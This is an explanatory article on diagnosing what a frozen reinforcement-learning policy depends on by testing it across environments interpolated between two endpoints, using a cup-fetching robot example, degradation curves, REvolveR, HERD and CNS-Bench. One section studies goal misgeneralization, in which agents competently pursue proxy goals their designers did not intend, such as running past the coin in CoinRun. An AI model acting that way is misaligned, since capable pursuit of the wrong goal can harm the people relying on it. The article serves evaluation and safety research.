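# Testing an agent on environments between two endpoints to find what its behaviour depends on

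## What the method measures and the terms it needs

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a number that scores the result. Over many attempts, training makes high-scoring actions more likely. Programs trained this way often work well in the environment where they learned and much worse elsewhere. To find out why, an evaluator can build a series of environments that leads step by step from one environment to another, and run the same trained program in each. A plot of the results shows where along the series performance changes, and further tests can link the change to particular properties of the environments.

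The parts of this procedure come from work on transferring control programs between robots, from benchmarks that disturb a robot's surroundings by graded amounts, from causal experiments on trained agents, and from studies of agents that pursue goals their designers did not intend. No single paper appears to set out the whole procedure, and it has no standard name.

### A robot, a kitchen and a workshop

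Suppose engineers have trained a robot to fetch a cup in a bright kitchen with a tiled floor (environment A), and its owners now want to use it in a dim workshop with a rough concrete floor (environment B). The robot's control program is the agent. At each moment the environment is in some state, which includes where the robot and the cup are and how the wheels grip. The agent receives an observation, here a camera image, and chooses an action, such as turning a wheel or closing the gripper. The policy is the rule it uses to choose, usually a neural network that gives each possible action a probability.

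An episode is one attempt, from a fresh start until the robot delivers the cup or time runs out. The return of an episode is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. The expected return is the average return over all possible episodes, weighted by their probability. If the robot earns 1 for delivering the cup and 0 otherwise, and γ is 1, the expected return is the probability that it delivers the cup.

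Moving the robot from kitchen to workshop exposes it to a distribution shift. Researchers have used that term inconsistently, sometimes for differences in the paths an agent takes and sometimes for differences between training data and later data. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos et al., 2026) defines a shift by its cause. It splits one step of interaction into five components: how the starting state arises, how a state becomes an observation, how the policy's output becomes an executed action, how the state changes after an action, and how the environment assigns reward. A shift requires a change in at least one of them. Dim light changes what the camera records of the same scene, a concrete floor changes how the robot moves after the same wheel command, and a cup that starts on a shelf instead of a table changes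 the starting state. Running the same network at lower numerical precision can also count, since it may alter the agent's actions.

The workshop therefore differs from the kitchen in several features at once, where a feature is any property of the environment that an evaluator can change on purpose. A robot that copes with the workshop's light may still skid on the concrete. Wibowo and colleagues warn that strong performance under one kind of shift does not establish robustness under another.

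### The path and the curve

The environments form a family M(α), indexed by a number α between 0 and 1, with M(0) = A and M(1) = B. The ordered series is the path, A and B are its endpoints, and α is the path position. Every other environment on the path is an intermediate environment. For example, M(0.5) might be a half-lit room with a moderately rough floor. The path position stays fixed during an episode. It is a simple case of what *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) calls a context, the seed or list of parameters that determines which environment the agent faces.

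The notation follows work on robot transfer. In *REvolveR*, Liu, Pathak and Kitani (2022) defined a continuous function E(α) that gives the source robot at α = 0 and the target robot at α = 1. In between, the robot's sizes, masses and motor parameters are weighted mixtures of the two robots' values, θ(α) = (1 − α)θ_S + αθ_T. For example, a five-fingered hand can become a two-fingered gripper by shrinking three of its fingers. When there are many parameters, many different sequences of robots can connect the source to the target, and *HERD* (2022), a later paper on the same problem, treats the choice among them as an optimization problem.

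Both papers use the path for teaching, retraining the policy on one intermediate robot after another until it can control the target. A diagnostic test must instead keep the policy frozen, so that its network doesn't change along the path. If the policy kept learning, it might perform well at B only because of what it had learned on the way.

The degradation curve is then

J(α) = the expected return of one frozen policy π in M(α).

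Treating return as a function of the environment predates the robot-transfer papers. In *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019) defined a policy's expected return for a given set of environment parameters, such as a robot's mass or the friction of its joints, and asked how a policy optimized under one setting performed under others. Despite the name "degradation curve", the definition does not require J(α) to fall steadily, or to fall at all.

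α also does not measure how much the agent's input has changed. *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026) describes a test of four policies on a small robot arm with two ordinary USB cameras. It covered 80 attempts, some at normal light and some at about one eleventh of it. The recorded images were barely darker in the dim light, and the paper concludes that its finding concerns the cameras more than the policies. If engineers dimmed the kitchen lamps for a robot with similar cameras, they could get a flat curve and learn very little about whether the policy needs a bright image.

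### Training at both ends, or only at one

How to interpret a curve depends on where the agent was trained. Suppose first that the engineers trained the robot in both the kitchen and the workshop. They know it can work in both, and they are testing whether it also works in the environments between them. It may not, because the network could have learned one routine for bright tiled rooms and another for dim concrete ones, and both might fail in a half-lit room. Kirk and colleagues describe this kind of test, in which the agent trains on two separate ranges of a parameter and the evaluator tests it on values between them. They rank it among the easier forms of generalization, provided the parameter has a natural order, as brightness does.

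It becomes harder when the endpoints differ in more than one feature. Kirk and colleagues give the example of an agent that sees low friction with normal gravity and low gravity with normal friction, but never sees both low at once. The cup-fetching robot would also face a new combination of familiar values if the path changed the floor before the light, because it would then have to cross a bright room with a concrete floor.

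Now suppose the engineers trained the robot only in the kitchen. We would expect some fall in performance, so the test is for finding how and where the robot fails on the way to B. This is a severe test. Kirk and colleagues note that benchmarks with a single training environment mostly vary only appearance, because there is no reason to expect standard methods to generalize correctly to values wholly outside their training.

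The word "interpolation" can be confusing here because reinforcement learning papers already use it to describe how test conditions relate to training conditions. In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) built three versions of each of six simulated control tasks: one with fixed default parameters, one with parameters drawn from a range around the defaults, and one with parameters drawn from outside that range. For example, a pendulum's length was 1 in the first version, 0.75 to 1.25 in the second, and either 0.5 to 0.75 or 1.25 to 1.5 in the third. They called a test interpolation when its parameters were similar to those in training and extrapolation when they were not. With PPO, a widely used training algorithm, agents trained and tested at the defaults succeeded in 78% of episodes; the interpolation score was 71% and the extrapolation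 score 48%. Later work, such as *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), likewise uses "interpolation" only for test values within the range of the training values.

By that usage, a robot trained only in the kitchen is extrapolating at every α above 0, even though each room it enters lies between A and B. Packer and colleagues' extrapolation score includes one such pairing, in which agents were trained at the defaults and tested in the range around them. The term "intermediate environment" avoids this clash because it describes only a place on the path, not the agent's training.

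### Why two scores are not enough

For the robot trained at both ends, high values of J(0) and J(1) contain no information about J(0.5). Suppose the robot trained only in the kitchen succeeds in 95% of episodes there and 20% in the workshop. The difference is a generalization gap, which Kirk and colleagues define as the return in the training environments minus the return in the test environments. They also give reasons to distrust it. A policy that acts at random can have a gap of zero, and the test environment may simply be harder, in which case even an excellent robot would lose some of those 75 points. A reference score, which is what a planner, a specialist agent or an optimal policy scores in the same environment, guards against the second problem.

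Even a fair gap does not show where between the endpoints performance falls. The robot might get a little worse at each step, or fail completely as soon as the light starts to fade. It might also do worse halfway than in the workshop, and there is some evidence that trained policies behave like this. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) reports tests of a household robot policy under disturbances at three levels of severity. Turning the camera did not lower average success at the mildest level, but lowered it by 18.8 percentage points at the middle level and 13.8 at the most severe. The confidence intervals exclude zero at the two higher levels, which supports a real loss at each but leaves open whether the loss is really smaller at the most severe level than at the middle one. Results on individual tasks were more erratic. Changing where the robot's base started lowered its success on a pan-soaking task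 by 5 points at the mildest level, 20 at the middle level and 5 at the most severe. This is one task, and chance may account for part of the variation, but an evaluator who tested only the normal and most severe conditions would have missed the 20-point loss.

Graded benchmarks measure a few points on the full curve. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), for example, sets out tests of robot manipulation in a normal condition and with the camera turned by 3, 6 and 12 degrees. Four points along one feature can reveal a dip, but they can only roughly locate a sudden drop between 6 and 12 degrees.

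The choice of test conditions can also hide a failure. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to collect a reward that was always in the southern quadrant of a square room. When tested with the reward there, the agent looked as capable as one trained on the whole room. When the researchers moved the reward, the agent collected it in 71% of cases in the west, 51% in the east and 23% in the north. They concluded that performance decays with distance from the training region. The result in the north fits that explanation, but the 20-point difference between east and west suggests that something besides distance also affected performance.

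### Two ways to earn a low return

If the robot brings nothing back from the workshop because it drove into a bench or closed its gripper on the air beside the cup, that is a competence failure, meaning that the agent no longer acts effectively towards any goal. But suppose the cup in the kitchen always stood by the window, and in the workshop the robot steers around the benches and waits at the window while the cup sits on a shelf behind it. This is goal misgeneralization, because the robot still acts effectively, but towards something its designers did not intend. The window is a proxy feature, one that went together with reward in training but was not what the designers wanted the agent to follow. The return is 0 in both cases, so J(α) cannot be used to distinguish them.

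Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made this distinction precise and gave the first experimental demonstrations, including an agent that ran past the coin it was supposed to collect in the video game CoinRun. They call the other case capability generalization failure. They define goal misgeneralization by comparing two explanations of an agent's trajectory τ, the record of its states and actions. The first is that the agent was pursuing some reward function R. The probability of the trajectory under this explanation, p_agt(τ), is a sum over candidate reward functions, each weighted by its prior plausibility. The second is that the agent was a device following a fixed rule without a goal, and p_dev(τ) is the corresponding sum over such rules. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the return in the new environment is low and p_agt(τ)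 is on average larger than p_dev(τ).

Langosco and colleagues checked the definition in a small gridworld, where the candidate goals were the squares an agent could reach. The calculated probability of being a goal-directed agent was 0.9999 for a policy that reliably walked to the goal's old position, and 0.07 for one that had memorized a single route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. They acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

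An easier approach is to record what the agent reached as well as what it earned. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, put 108 agents into mazes containing two objects and counted how often each agent reached each object first, and how often it ran out of time without reaching either. They then gave every object a score for each agent, and those scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs not used to fit them. The mazes were tiny, but the result counts against the assumption that agents merely act aimlessly outside their training. For the cup-fetching robot, the tester would record whether it ended at the cup, at the window or somewhere else. "Somewhere else" would still be ambiguous, since the robot might be heading for a third thing that nobody listed.

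The difference matters for safety as well as diagnosis. An incompetent robot causes accidents, but Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent that capably pursues the wrong goal can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) divides safe generalization into two requirements: the policy must act capably in new situations, and it must use that capability for the intended goal. A policy can fail the second requirement when a proxy goal calls for much the same behaviour as the intended goal throughout training.

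In practice, the distinction is less clear than the definitions suggest. A robot that can't see the cup in poor light will also drive to the window if it goes where cups have always been, so it is hard to tell whether its goal is wrong or only its eyesight. One way to find out is a cue conflict, a test in which two features that agreed in training point to different actions. Here, the test would keep the lights on and put the cup at the far end of the room from the window. If the robot still drives to the window, poor light is not the reason.

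## Building the environments between the two endpoints

The evaluator starts by listing every feature that differs between A and B. If a feature missing from the list keeps its value from A along the whole path, the last environment isn't B. If it changes partway without anyone recording it, the degradation curve will show an effect with no apparent cause.

### Listing the differences

Wibowo and colleagues distinguish five components, which make a useful checklist because together they cover one full step of interaction. The researchers changed each component separately in a 30-by-30 gridworld. The table lists their changes beside possible differences between the kitchen and the workshop.

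| Component | Change in the gridworld | Possible difference for the cup-fetching robot | A way to make it gradual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Agent starts on the right side instead of the bottom | Cup on a shelf instead of a table | Raise the surface that holds the cup |
| Observation | The visible patch of squares shifts by one square along both axes | Camera mounted lower | Lower the camera by a centimetre at a time |
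| Execution of actions | The network's outputs are rounded to fixed steps | Cheaper processor with lower precision | Coarsen the rounding |
| Dynamics | Obstacles move one square per step instead of standing still | Rough concrete instead of tiles | Interpolate the friction |
| Reward | Movement, obstacle and target rewards go from −0.0001, −10 and +10 to −0.1, −1 and +1 | Owners now penalize slow delivery | Interpolate the penalty |

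Observation and execution are easy to overlook. Wibowo and colleagues sorted eleven published experiments by component and found none that changed either, though they chose the studies as illustrations and did not search systematically.

Some differences could go under more than one heading, and the taxonomy settles these cases by convention. Appearance and layout that stay fixed throughout an episode belong to the starting state. Appearance or lighting that changes during the episode belongs to the dynamics, as does noise that enters after the policy has chosen an action. The camera's position, angle and field of view belong to observation. By this convention, the workshop's dim light is part of the starting state, although it could just as naturally be described as a change in what the camera records of the same scene. For building a path, the heading matters less than giving the light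 its own entry, so that no other difference changes with it unnoticed.

A frozen policy does not normally receive the reward as an input, so changing only the reward affects the scoring but not the behaviour. In that case, if the reward values change linearly from A to B, the expected return also changes linearly. It is simpler to keep one scoring rule for the whole path and rescore the recorded episodes if the other rule matters.

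The list has to come from the simulator's settings or from measurements of the two places, because two changes can hide each other in recordings from A and B. Wibowo and colleagues give an example. At first, an agent begins 70% of its episodes on the left, and its camera works normally. Later, it begins only 30% of them there, but the camera mirrors the image. The first image shows "left" 70% of the time in both cases, so an evaluator who compares only first images would find no difference.

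### Matching parts and interpolating numbers

When A and B differ in friction or mass, the environments between them can use intermediate values. This requires A and B to have the same set of parameters, which a five-fingered hand and a two-fingered gripper do not. Liu and colleagues handle this mismatch in two stages.

Liu and colleagues begin by matching the structure of the two robots. Each robot is a tree whose nodes are rigid parts and whose edges are joints. Starting from a root in each tree, they pair up the parts, and wherever one robot lacks a part, they add one of zero size. They choose the roots that need the fewest additions. The two-fingered gripper gets three zero-sized fingers attached to its palm. The lists that record its state and actions become longer, with zeros in the new places, but it moves as it did before.

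Both robots now have the same parameters, and the weighted mixture described earlier has the general form

θ(α) = (1 − f(α))θ_A + f(α)θ_B,

where f is a continuous function with f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1. Liu and colleagues used f(α) = α. In practice they edited the file that describes the robot to the physics simulator, and generated a large number of robots in advance, about a thousand, so as not to build a new one for every run.

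The choice of f changes where environments lie on the path, but not which environments are on it. Suppose a policy collapses when friction is halfway between its two values. With f(α) = α the collapse appears at α = 0.5, and with f(α) = α² it appears at about 0.71. The choice of scale has a similar effect. Halfway between friction coefficients of 0.1 and 1 is 0.55 on a linear scale and about 0.32 on a logarithmic one. The steepness of a degradation curve therefore depends partly on the evaluator's choice of f and scale, so test reports should give the physical values as well as α.

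Body parts that grow from zero size make it harder to test a frozen policy. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, a simulated four-legged robot grows additional legs from the tips of its feet. At first the new legs have almost no length or mass, so their movement hardly affects the reward and the policy doesn't learn to control them. Liu and colleagues observed that these legs moved at random, which did no harm on the original robot but made the same policy struggle at first on the target robot. They took this as a reason to keep training along the path. In a diagnostic test, performance would fall as the new legs grew, but the drop would mostly measure how much an uncontrolled leg disturbs the others. An evaluator could lock the new joints, but would then be testing a robot that carries dead weight.

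Moving two parameters the same fraction of the way between the endpoints does not necessarily change the environment by the same amount. Wibowo and colleagues report results from the Robust Gymnasium benchmark for a simulated running robot that earned a return of 5,751 without noise. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 reduced the return to 901 when it affected the observations, and to 3,790 when it affected the actions. They caution that equal standard deviations need not be equally strong changes, so these figures do not establish that the policy is more sensitive to noise in its observations than in its actions.

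### Choosing among many paths

When A and B differ in a single number, there is only one direct path between them. *HERD* turns a dexterous hand into a commercial gripper and arm by changing 40 independent parameters for one target robot and 42 for another. Each parameter has its own progress from 0 to 1, so with 40 parameters a path runs between opposite corners of a 40-dimensional cube. *REvolveR* follows the straight diagonal, advancing every parameter at the same rate. An evaluator could instead change the parameters one at a time, in any order. There are 6 possible orders for three parameters, 120 for five, and about 8 × 10⁴⁷ for forty.

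The *HERD* algorithm chooses its route while it trains the policy. When the policy's success rate on the next robot falls below about two thirds, the algorithm tries 72 small random changes to the robot, estimates which direction raises the reward most, and combines that direction with the direction towards the target. On three manipulation tasks with a three-fingered target gripper, the policy reached 80% success in about a quarter fewer training iterations than with the straight path (13,398 against 17,652 for opening a door). The algorithm does not guarantee the best route.

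These figures measure how much training was needed, not how a frozen policy scored, but they are good evidence that two paths with the same endpoints can differ in difficulty for a policy. They also show why an evaluator should not use the same algorithm, which avoids the robots on which the policy does badly. Those robots are the ones of interest in a diagnostic test. Choosing the path after seeing the scores can introduce the same bias, so it is better to fix the path in advance, and ideally to fix two or three.

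For the cup-fetching robot, one path could change the light and floor together, a second could change the light first, and a third could change the floor first. If the robot fails in the dim, tiled room but not in the bright, concrete one, its performance will drop at different points along the second and third paths. The first path passes through neither room because it never changes one feature without the other, so it cannot separate their effects.

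### Differences with no halfway value

Some differences between the endpoints are categorical, such as whether a wall is present or whether an object is a cup or a bottle. These have no numerical values to interpolate between. *HERD* acknowledges a limit of this kind in its method, which can interpolate between the shapes of a hand and a gripper but not between a gripper and a suction cup, which hold things in different ways.

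The evaluator can then turn A into B through a series of edits that each change one thing. If there are K edits, the environment after k of them has path position k/K. These positions put the environments in order but don't measure how much they differ, since one edit may matter far more than the rest. Suppose B has a wall of five squares across a corridor, and the evaluator adds the squares one at a time. The first four leave a gap, so the robot needs at most a small detour. The fifth closes the corridor, so the robot has to go through another room. Nearly all of the change in the task comes from the last edit, whichever square it adds.

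Each step should contain only one edit, and a set of robot-arm tests that Wibowo and colleagues analyse shows why. The easy condition changes the background, the medium condition adds moving lights and a new colour for the arm, and the hard condition adds a moving video behind the scene. An agent trained with a method called SGQN lost about 38%, 65% and 66% of its baseline return in the three conditions, and one trained with another method, SRM, lost about 40%, 66% and 86%. (The losses are approximate because Wibowo and colleagues read the baselines off published training curves.) The agents' losses were nearly equal until the video was added, when the SRM agent lost another 20 points and the SGQN agent almost none. Because that step made only one edit, the difference can be attributed to the video. The middle step made two edits, so we can't tell from these figures whether the lights or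 the arm's colour caused the additional loss of about 26 points.

Some differences that look discrete can be made gradual. A wall can rise from the floor, and Liu and colleagues note that their α can also describe how far an object has changed continuously from one shape to another, so a cup could stretch into a bottle. But a gradual change in shape can still have a sudden effect. A wheeled robot rolls over a one-centimetre wall but may stop at a three-centimetre one.

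### Three ways to change appearance

Evaluators can vary appearance with several tools, which produce different kinds of intermediate environment. Appearance also tends to contain more features than the list suggests. For instance, the robot benchmark *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) varies the intensity, direction and colour of the light and the pattern of shadows, all under the heading of light conditions. A path from a bright kitchen to a dim workshop might need to vary all four.

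The easiest method is to blend pixels. *The Distracting Control Suite* (2021), a set of simulated control tasks with visual distractions, replaces the plain background with video. In one experiment it mixes the two, giving the video a weight β and the original background a weight 1 − β. This creates a path with exact endpoints, but the images between them are double exposures that no camera in either environment would record. An agent that fails at β = 0.5 may therefore be failing because of the overlap.

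The suite changes colours differently, using a number between 0 and 1 to set the greatest distance that each colour channel may move from its original value. Every episode draws a new colour within that distance. A setting of 0.5 therefore covers a range of colours, including some close to the original, so each point on a curve over these settings averages easy and hard cases. Such a curve can be useful for measuring general robustness, but its settings do not form a path from the colour in A to the colour in B.

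Changing the settings of the renderer, the program that draws the simulated scene, avoids the double exposure, because a half-lit room made this way is one that could exist. *RoboPRO* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, multiplies the lighting by a factor from 0.4 to 1.8 and varies the table's metallic setting from 0 to 0.8 and its roughness from 0.05 to 0.95. The scene's layout, the robot's pose and the goal stay fixed. The benchmark draws these values at random for each episode, whereas an evaluator building a path would set them in order. Other changes have no setting that can be adjusted gradually. For example, *RoboPRO* changes the texture of furniture by choosing from a pool of 1,000 images, and two wood grains have no natural midpoint.

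Falling snow and painted styles are hard to produce with either tool, so researchers have begun to use generative models for them. The most detailed test of this approach comes from image classification.

### Generated images in CNS-Bench

*CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen et al., 2025) tested more than 40 image classifiers on pictures that change gradually, for example by adding more and more snow to a picture of a fox. The pictures came from Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text by removing noise in many small steps. To add snow, the researchers trained a LoRA adapter, which is a small set of adjustments to the model's weights. The adjusted weights are θ + s·θ_LoRA, where setting the scale s to 0 leaves the picture unchanged and larger values add more snow. Changing the prompt from "a picture of a fox" to "a picture of a fox in heavy snow" would have given no pictures in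 between, and often a different fox. The researchers switched the adapter on only for the last 75% of the denoising steps, when the layout has largely settled, so that the fox would stay where it was.

Each of the 1,400 combinations of 100 kinds of object and 14 changes had its own adapter. The changes included heavy snow, fog and sandstorms, as well as cartoon, sculpture and tattoo styles. Training the adapters took around 2,000 hours of processor time. Each picture then appeared at six adapter scales from 0 to 2.5.

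A slider can change a picture so much that its object is no longer recognizable. If too much cartoon style does this to a saxophone, a classifier that "fails" on the picture has made no mistake. The researchers checked a sample of pictures with automatic classifiers and human labellers. Of the 2,966 pictures at each scale that started out valid, 2,955 still showed their object at scale 0.5, but only 2,110 did at 2.5. Because more pictures lose their object at the far end of the path, any classifier's curve would fall too steeply there.

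Dünkel and colleagues therefore built a filter from four automatic tests. Two measure how well the picture matches a text description, using CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. The other two measure how similar the picture is to its unaltered version, using CLIP and a second vision model, DINOv2. The filter discards a picture that fails any two of the tests. Judged against the human labels, it caught 88% of the spoiled pictures and discarded 12% of the good ones. A filter that used only CLIP's match with the text caught 90% of the spoiled pictures but discarded 36% of the good ones. The good pictures it discarded tended to be hard to classify, so removing them made a classifier look more robust than it was. The combined filter gave a curve close to the one from the human-checked pictures.

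The researchers kept 192,168 of the 420,000 generated pictures, or 46%. They kept a picture only if its versions at all six scales passed, which left 32,028 at each scale. This is a good design because every point on the curve is then based on the same set of scenes. In a final check, human viewers found that 3 of 300 pictures did not show the right object.

The continuous scale also lets researchers record a failure point for each picture, which is the smallest scale at which the classifier gets it wrong. This is min{S : f(X(S)) ≠ c}, where f is the classifier, X(S) is the picture at scale S and c is the correct class. A histogram of these points shows whether failures arrive gradually or together. Failures built up gradually with snow, but most of those with the cartoon style came at around 1.5. The researchers suggest that classifiers may have started labelling the cartoon-style pictures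 "comic book", which is one of the possible labels. As pictures became more like paintings, failures increased steadily for a classifier called DeiT3 but jumped at 1.5 for another called ConvNeXt.

Rankings also changed with severity. On the painting style, a standard vision transformer did better than the other architectures at a low scale and worse at a high one. The reversal was larger in the averages over all 14 changes. ResNet-50, an older and widely used classifier, was right on 91% of the unaltered pictures, against 87% for a large CLIP model, but at scale 2.5 it was right on 72% and the CLIP model on 82%. This comparison calls for caution because the filter uses CLIP and may have kept pictures that suit CLIP models. Still, a single test would have ranked ResNet-50 above the CLIP model at scale 1 and below it at scale 2.

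Equal steps on the slider do not always produce equal changes in the picture. When the researchers raised the scale by 0.5, CLIP's measure of how strongly the picture showed the intended change went up in only 73% of cases. Human viewers could clearly identify the change in 24% of pictures at scale 1, 49% at 1.5 and 84% at 2.5. Many of the curves may therefore start flat only because the pictures had not changed much yet. Dünkel and colleagues also acknowledge that the generator's training data links concepts, so adding snow may alter other things, and a failure cannot always be attributed to the snow alone.

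A slider may also miss the far endpoint, because it starts at A and moves in the direction of a concept, and nothing ensures that it arrives at B. This is a real limitation for an evaluator with a particular B in mind. On generated pictures with snow, rain or fog, a classifier's accuracy stayed at around 95% up to scale 1.5 and then declined, but it remained above the 68% the classifier scored on real photographs of bad weather. The researchers attribute the gap to other differences in the photographs, such as image quality, but generated weather that is milder than real weather would produce the same gap.

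### What carries over to agents

An agent's actions decide what it sees next, whereas a classifier sees each picture once and its answer has no effect on the next one. If an evaluator altered each camera frame separately, the snow could jump from frame to frame, and the agent would face flicker found in neither endpoint environment. It would be safer to alter a texture or background once and have the renderer draw it from every angle.

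Errors also accumulate over an episode. If each frame has an independent 1% chance of being spoiled, an episode of 100 frames has a 63% chance of containing at least one spoiled frame. An error rate that is harmless for testing classifiers could affect most episodes, although a single bad frame may not matter to an agent that looks again a moment later.

Keeping the same scenes at every scale also works well on a path. The evaluator would run the same starting positions and random seeds at each value of α, so that a difference between two points cannot come from easier starts. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (2026) similarly gives the six robot policies it compares the same set of ten prepared disturbances at each of three levels of severity, with each disturbance paired with a particular starting state.

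Failure points can also be used here. The failure point of an episode is the smallest α at which the agent fails from a given start. But a policy that samples its actions may succeed on one run and fail on another from the same start, so the evaluator has to repeat each run or fix the random numbers. An agent may also fail at α = 0.4 and succeed again at α = 0.6, and the failure point doesn't show the success at 0.6.

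### Two ways of mixing A and B

An evaluator might mix environments A and B instead of building something between them. There are at least two ways to do this. For a frozen policy, simple mathematics determines much of what the curve can look like before anyone runs a test.

One way is to mix whole episodes. With probability 1 − λ the episode takes place in A, and with probability λ in B. The expected return is

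J_mix(λ) = (1 − λ)J(A) + λJ(B).

This follows directly from the meaning of an average. Provided the agent carries no memory from one episode to the next, a frozen policy behaves in an A episode exactly as it would if B did not exist. The curve is a straight line between the endpoint scores. If the robot succeeds in 95% of episodes in the kitchen and 20% in the workshop, it will succeed in 57.5% of an equal mixture, whether it relies on the light, the floor or the position of the window. Any other policy with the same two endpoint scores would produce the same line. The result therefore contains no information about features. (Retraining the agent on each mixture is a different experiment, since the policy then changes with λ, and the curve can bend.)

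The same thing can happen in disguise. An evaluator who has no halfway value for a wall may decide to include it in half of the episodes, but that is only a mixture of A and B. If two features switch independently, each with probability λ, the curve does bend:

J(λ) = (1 − λ)²J(bright, tiles) + λ(1 − λ)[J(bright, concrete) + J(dim, tiles)] + λ²J(dim, concrete).

Everything in it still comes from four scores, and it is easier to measure those four directly.

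The other way is to mix at every step. After each action, the next state comes from A's dynamics with probability 1 − α and from B's with probability α. Suppose there are finitely many states, the policy has no memory, and observations are the same in both environments, so that the policy's action probabilities in each state don't depend on α. Let P_A and P_B be the tables of probabilities, under this policy, of moving from each state to each other state in one step. In the mixed environment the table is P_α = (1 − α)P_A + αP_B. Let r_α list the expected reward for the next step from each state, and let v_α list the expected return from each state. The return from a state is the next reward plus the discounted return from wherever the agent ends up, so

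v_α = r_α + γP_αv_α, and hence v_α = (I − γP_α)⁻¹r_α,

where I is the identity matrix. Weighting the starting states by their probabilities μ gives

J(α) = μᵀ(I − γP_α)⁻¹r_α.

The inverse exists whenever γ is below 1, because each row of P_α adds up to 1, so multiplying by γP_α shrinks the largest absolute entry of any nonzero vector. By the standard formula for an inverse, each of its entries is a ratio of polynomials in α whose denominator is never zero between α = 0 and α = 1. The expected rewards r_α are also polynomials in α, so J(α) is smooth, with no jumps or corners.

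A smooth curve can nevertheless be extremely steep. Take a robot with two states, working and stuck. It earns 1 for each step it begins in the working state and 0 when stuck, and once stuck it stays stuck. In A it never gets stuck, and in B it gets stuck after the first step. In the mixed environment it gets stuck with probability α at each step, which gives

P_α = [1 − α, α; 0, 1], r = (1, 0), μ = (1, 0), and J(α) = 1/(1 − γ + γα).

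With γ = 0.99, the two kinds of mixing give very different curves between the same endpoints:

| Path position (α or λ) | Return when mixing at every step | Return when mixing whole episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 50.3 | 99.0 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 90.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 50.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The return has fallen by half after 1% of the path, although the policy behaves the same way throughout. It falls this quickly because success requires many steps without an accident, so a small risk at each step adds up. An evaluator who tested at intervals of 0.1 would see a sudden drop and might wrongly conclude that the policy had switched to a different behaviour.

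Liu and colleagues derive a related bound for robots whose parameters change continuously. Suppose a change in α alters the robot's next state by at most L₁ times that change, and the values of two states differ by at most L₂ times the distance between them. Then, for small enough changes, the policy's expected value changes by at most γL₁L₂/(1 − γ) times the change in α. With γ = 0.99, the factor γ/(1 − γ) is 99, so this bound also allows the expected value to fall very steeply.

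Neither result rules out jumps on the paths that evaluators are most likely to build. A moderately rough floor differs from one that changes at random from tile to concrete under the wheels. Physical parameters can also have thresholds, as with the wall that the robot either rolls over or doesn't, and Liu and colleagues' assumptions fail at a threshold. Changing the image can cause a jump too, because a policy that always takes its highest-scoring action may go left at one brightness and right at a slightly lower one.

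### Checking the intermediate environments

Every intermediate environment must be solvable, not just A and B. Suppose the kitchen's front door is open and its back door shut, while in the workshop it is the other way round. If the path shuts the front door before it opens the back door, the environment in between is a sealed room, and every policy will score 0 there. Opening the back door first removes the problem. The mistake is harder to spot when changes are gradual. A doorway that narrows from 90 to 40 centimetres becomes impassable for a robot 60 centimetres wide at α = 0.6, and if it is the only way to the cup, the robot cannot succeed beyond that point. A reference score in each environment, such as that of a planner that knows the full layout, will reveal such cases.

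An intermediate environment can be solvable but no longer pose the same task. If the cup stands on a table in A and on a shelf in B, the halfway point may be in mid-air or inside a cupboard. If the cup gradually turns into a bottle, a robot told to fetch a cup is arguably right to ignore it past some point. The evaluator needs someone who doesn't know how the agent did to judge a sample of the intermediate environments. Dünkel and colleagues had two people label each doubtful picture and let them answer that it only partly showed its object. A "partly" option seems useful for agents too, since it marks the intermediate environments where a failure is hard to interpret.

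The hardest problem to rule out is an artefact, something that the construction introduces and that neither A nor B contains. The double exposure is an obvious example, and *HERD* contains a less obvious one. Unexpected collisions between the hand and the arm of its intermediate robots can make the simulation unstable, so *HERD* switches those collisions off and lets the parts pass through each other. This is reasonable for training, but a frozen policy might do well on such a robot by moving in ways no real robot could.

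One control is to apply the same construction without changing the feature. For example, the evaluator could blend the kitchen background with a second picture of the kitchen. If the agent does as badly as it did with the workshop blended in, the blending itself probably caused the failure. Generated pictures need a similar comparison at scale 0, where no snow has been added. Dünkel and colleagues found that ResNet-50 recognized 68% of pictures from the unmodified generator and 74% after they adapted the generator's pictures to resemble the classifier's training photographs. Some of the errors at scale 0 therefore came from the generator.

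Discarding every environment that fails these checks can distort the curve. Hard but valid environments are the most likely to fail by mistake, as happened with the CLIP filter, and they tend to lie towards one end of the path. The evaluator should therefore record how many environments fail at each value of α and have a person look at some of them.

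## Measuring performance at each step

Once the intermediate environments pass these checks, the evaluator runs the frozen policy in each one. The average return at each path position is enough to draw a degradation curve, but explaining the curve requires more detailed records of the same episodes.

### What to record

For every episode, the evaluator should record the return, whether the agent succeeded, and whether it reached the intended goal, a proxy goal or neither. Agents with the same success rate can fail in very different ways. For example, two cup-fetching robots may each succeed in 40 of 100 episodes at α = 0.5, but one ends at the window in 55 of its 60 failures and the other in only 4 of its 60.

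*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* scores the same policy on two goals. In one of its environments, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner during training. One reward function gives a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, and the other gives 1 for reaching the corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, a low cheese score with a high corner score suggests goal misgeneralization.

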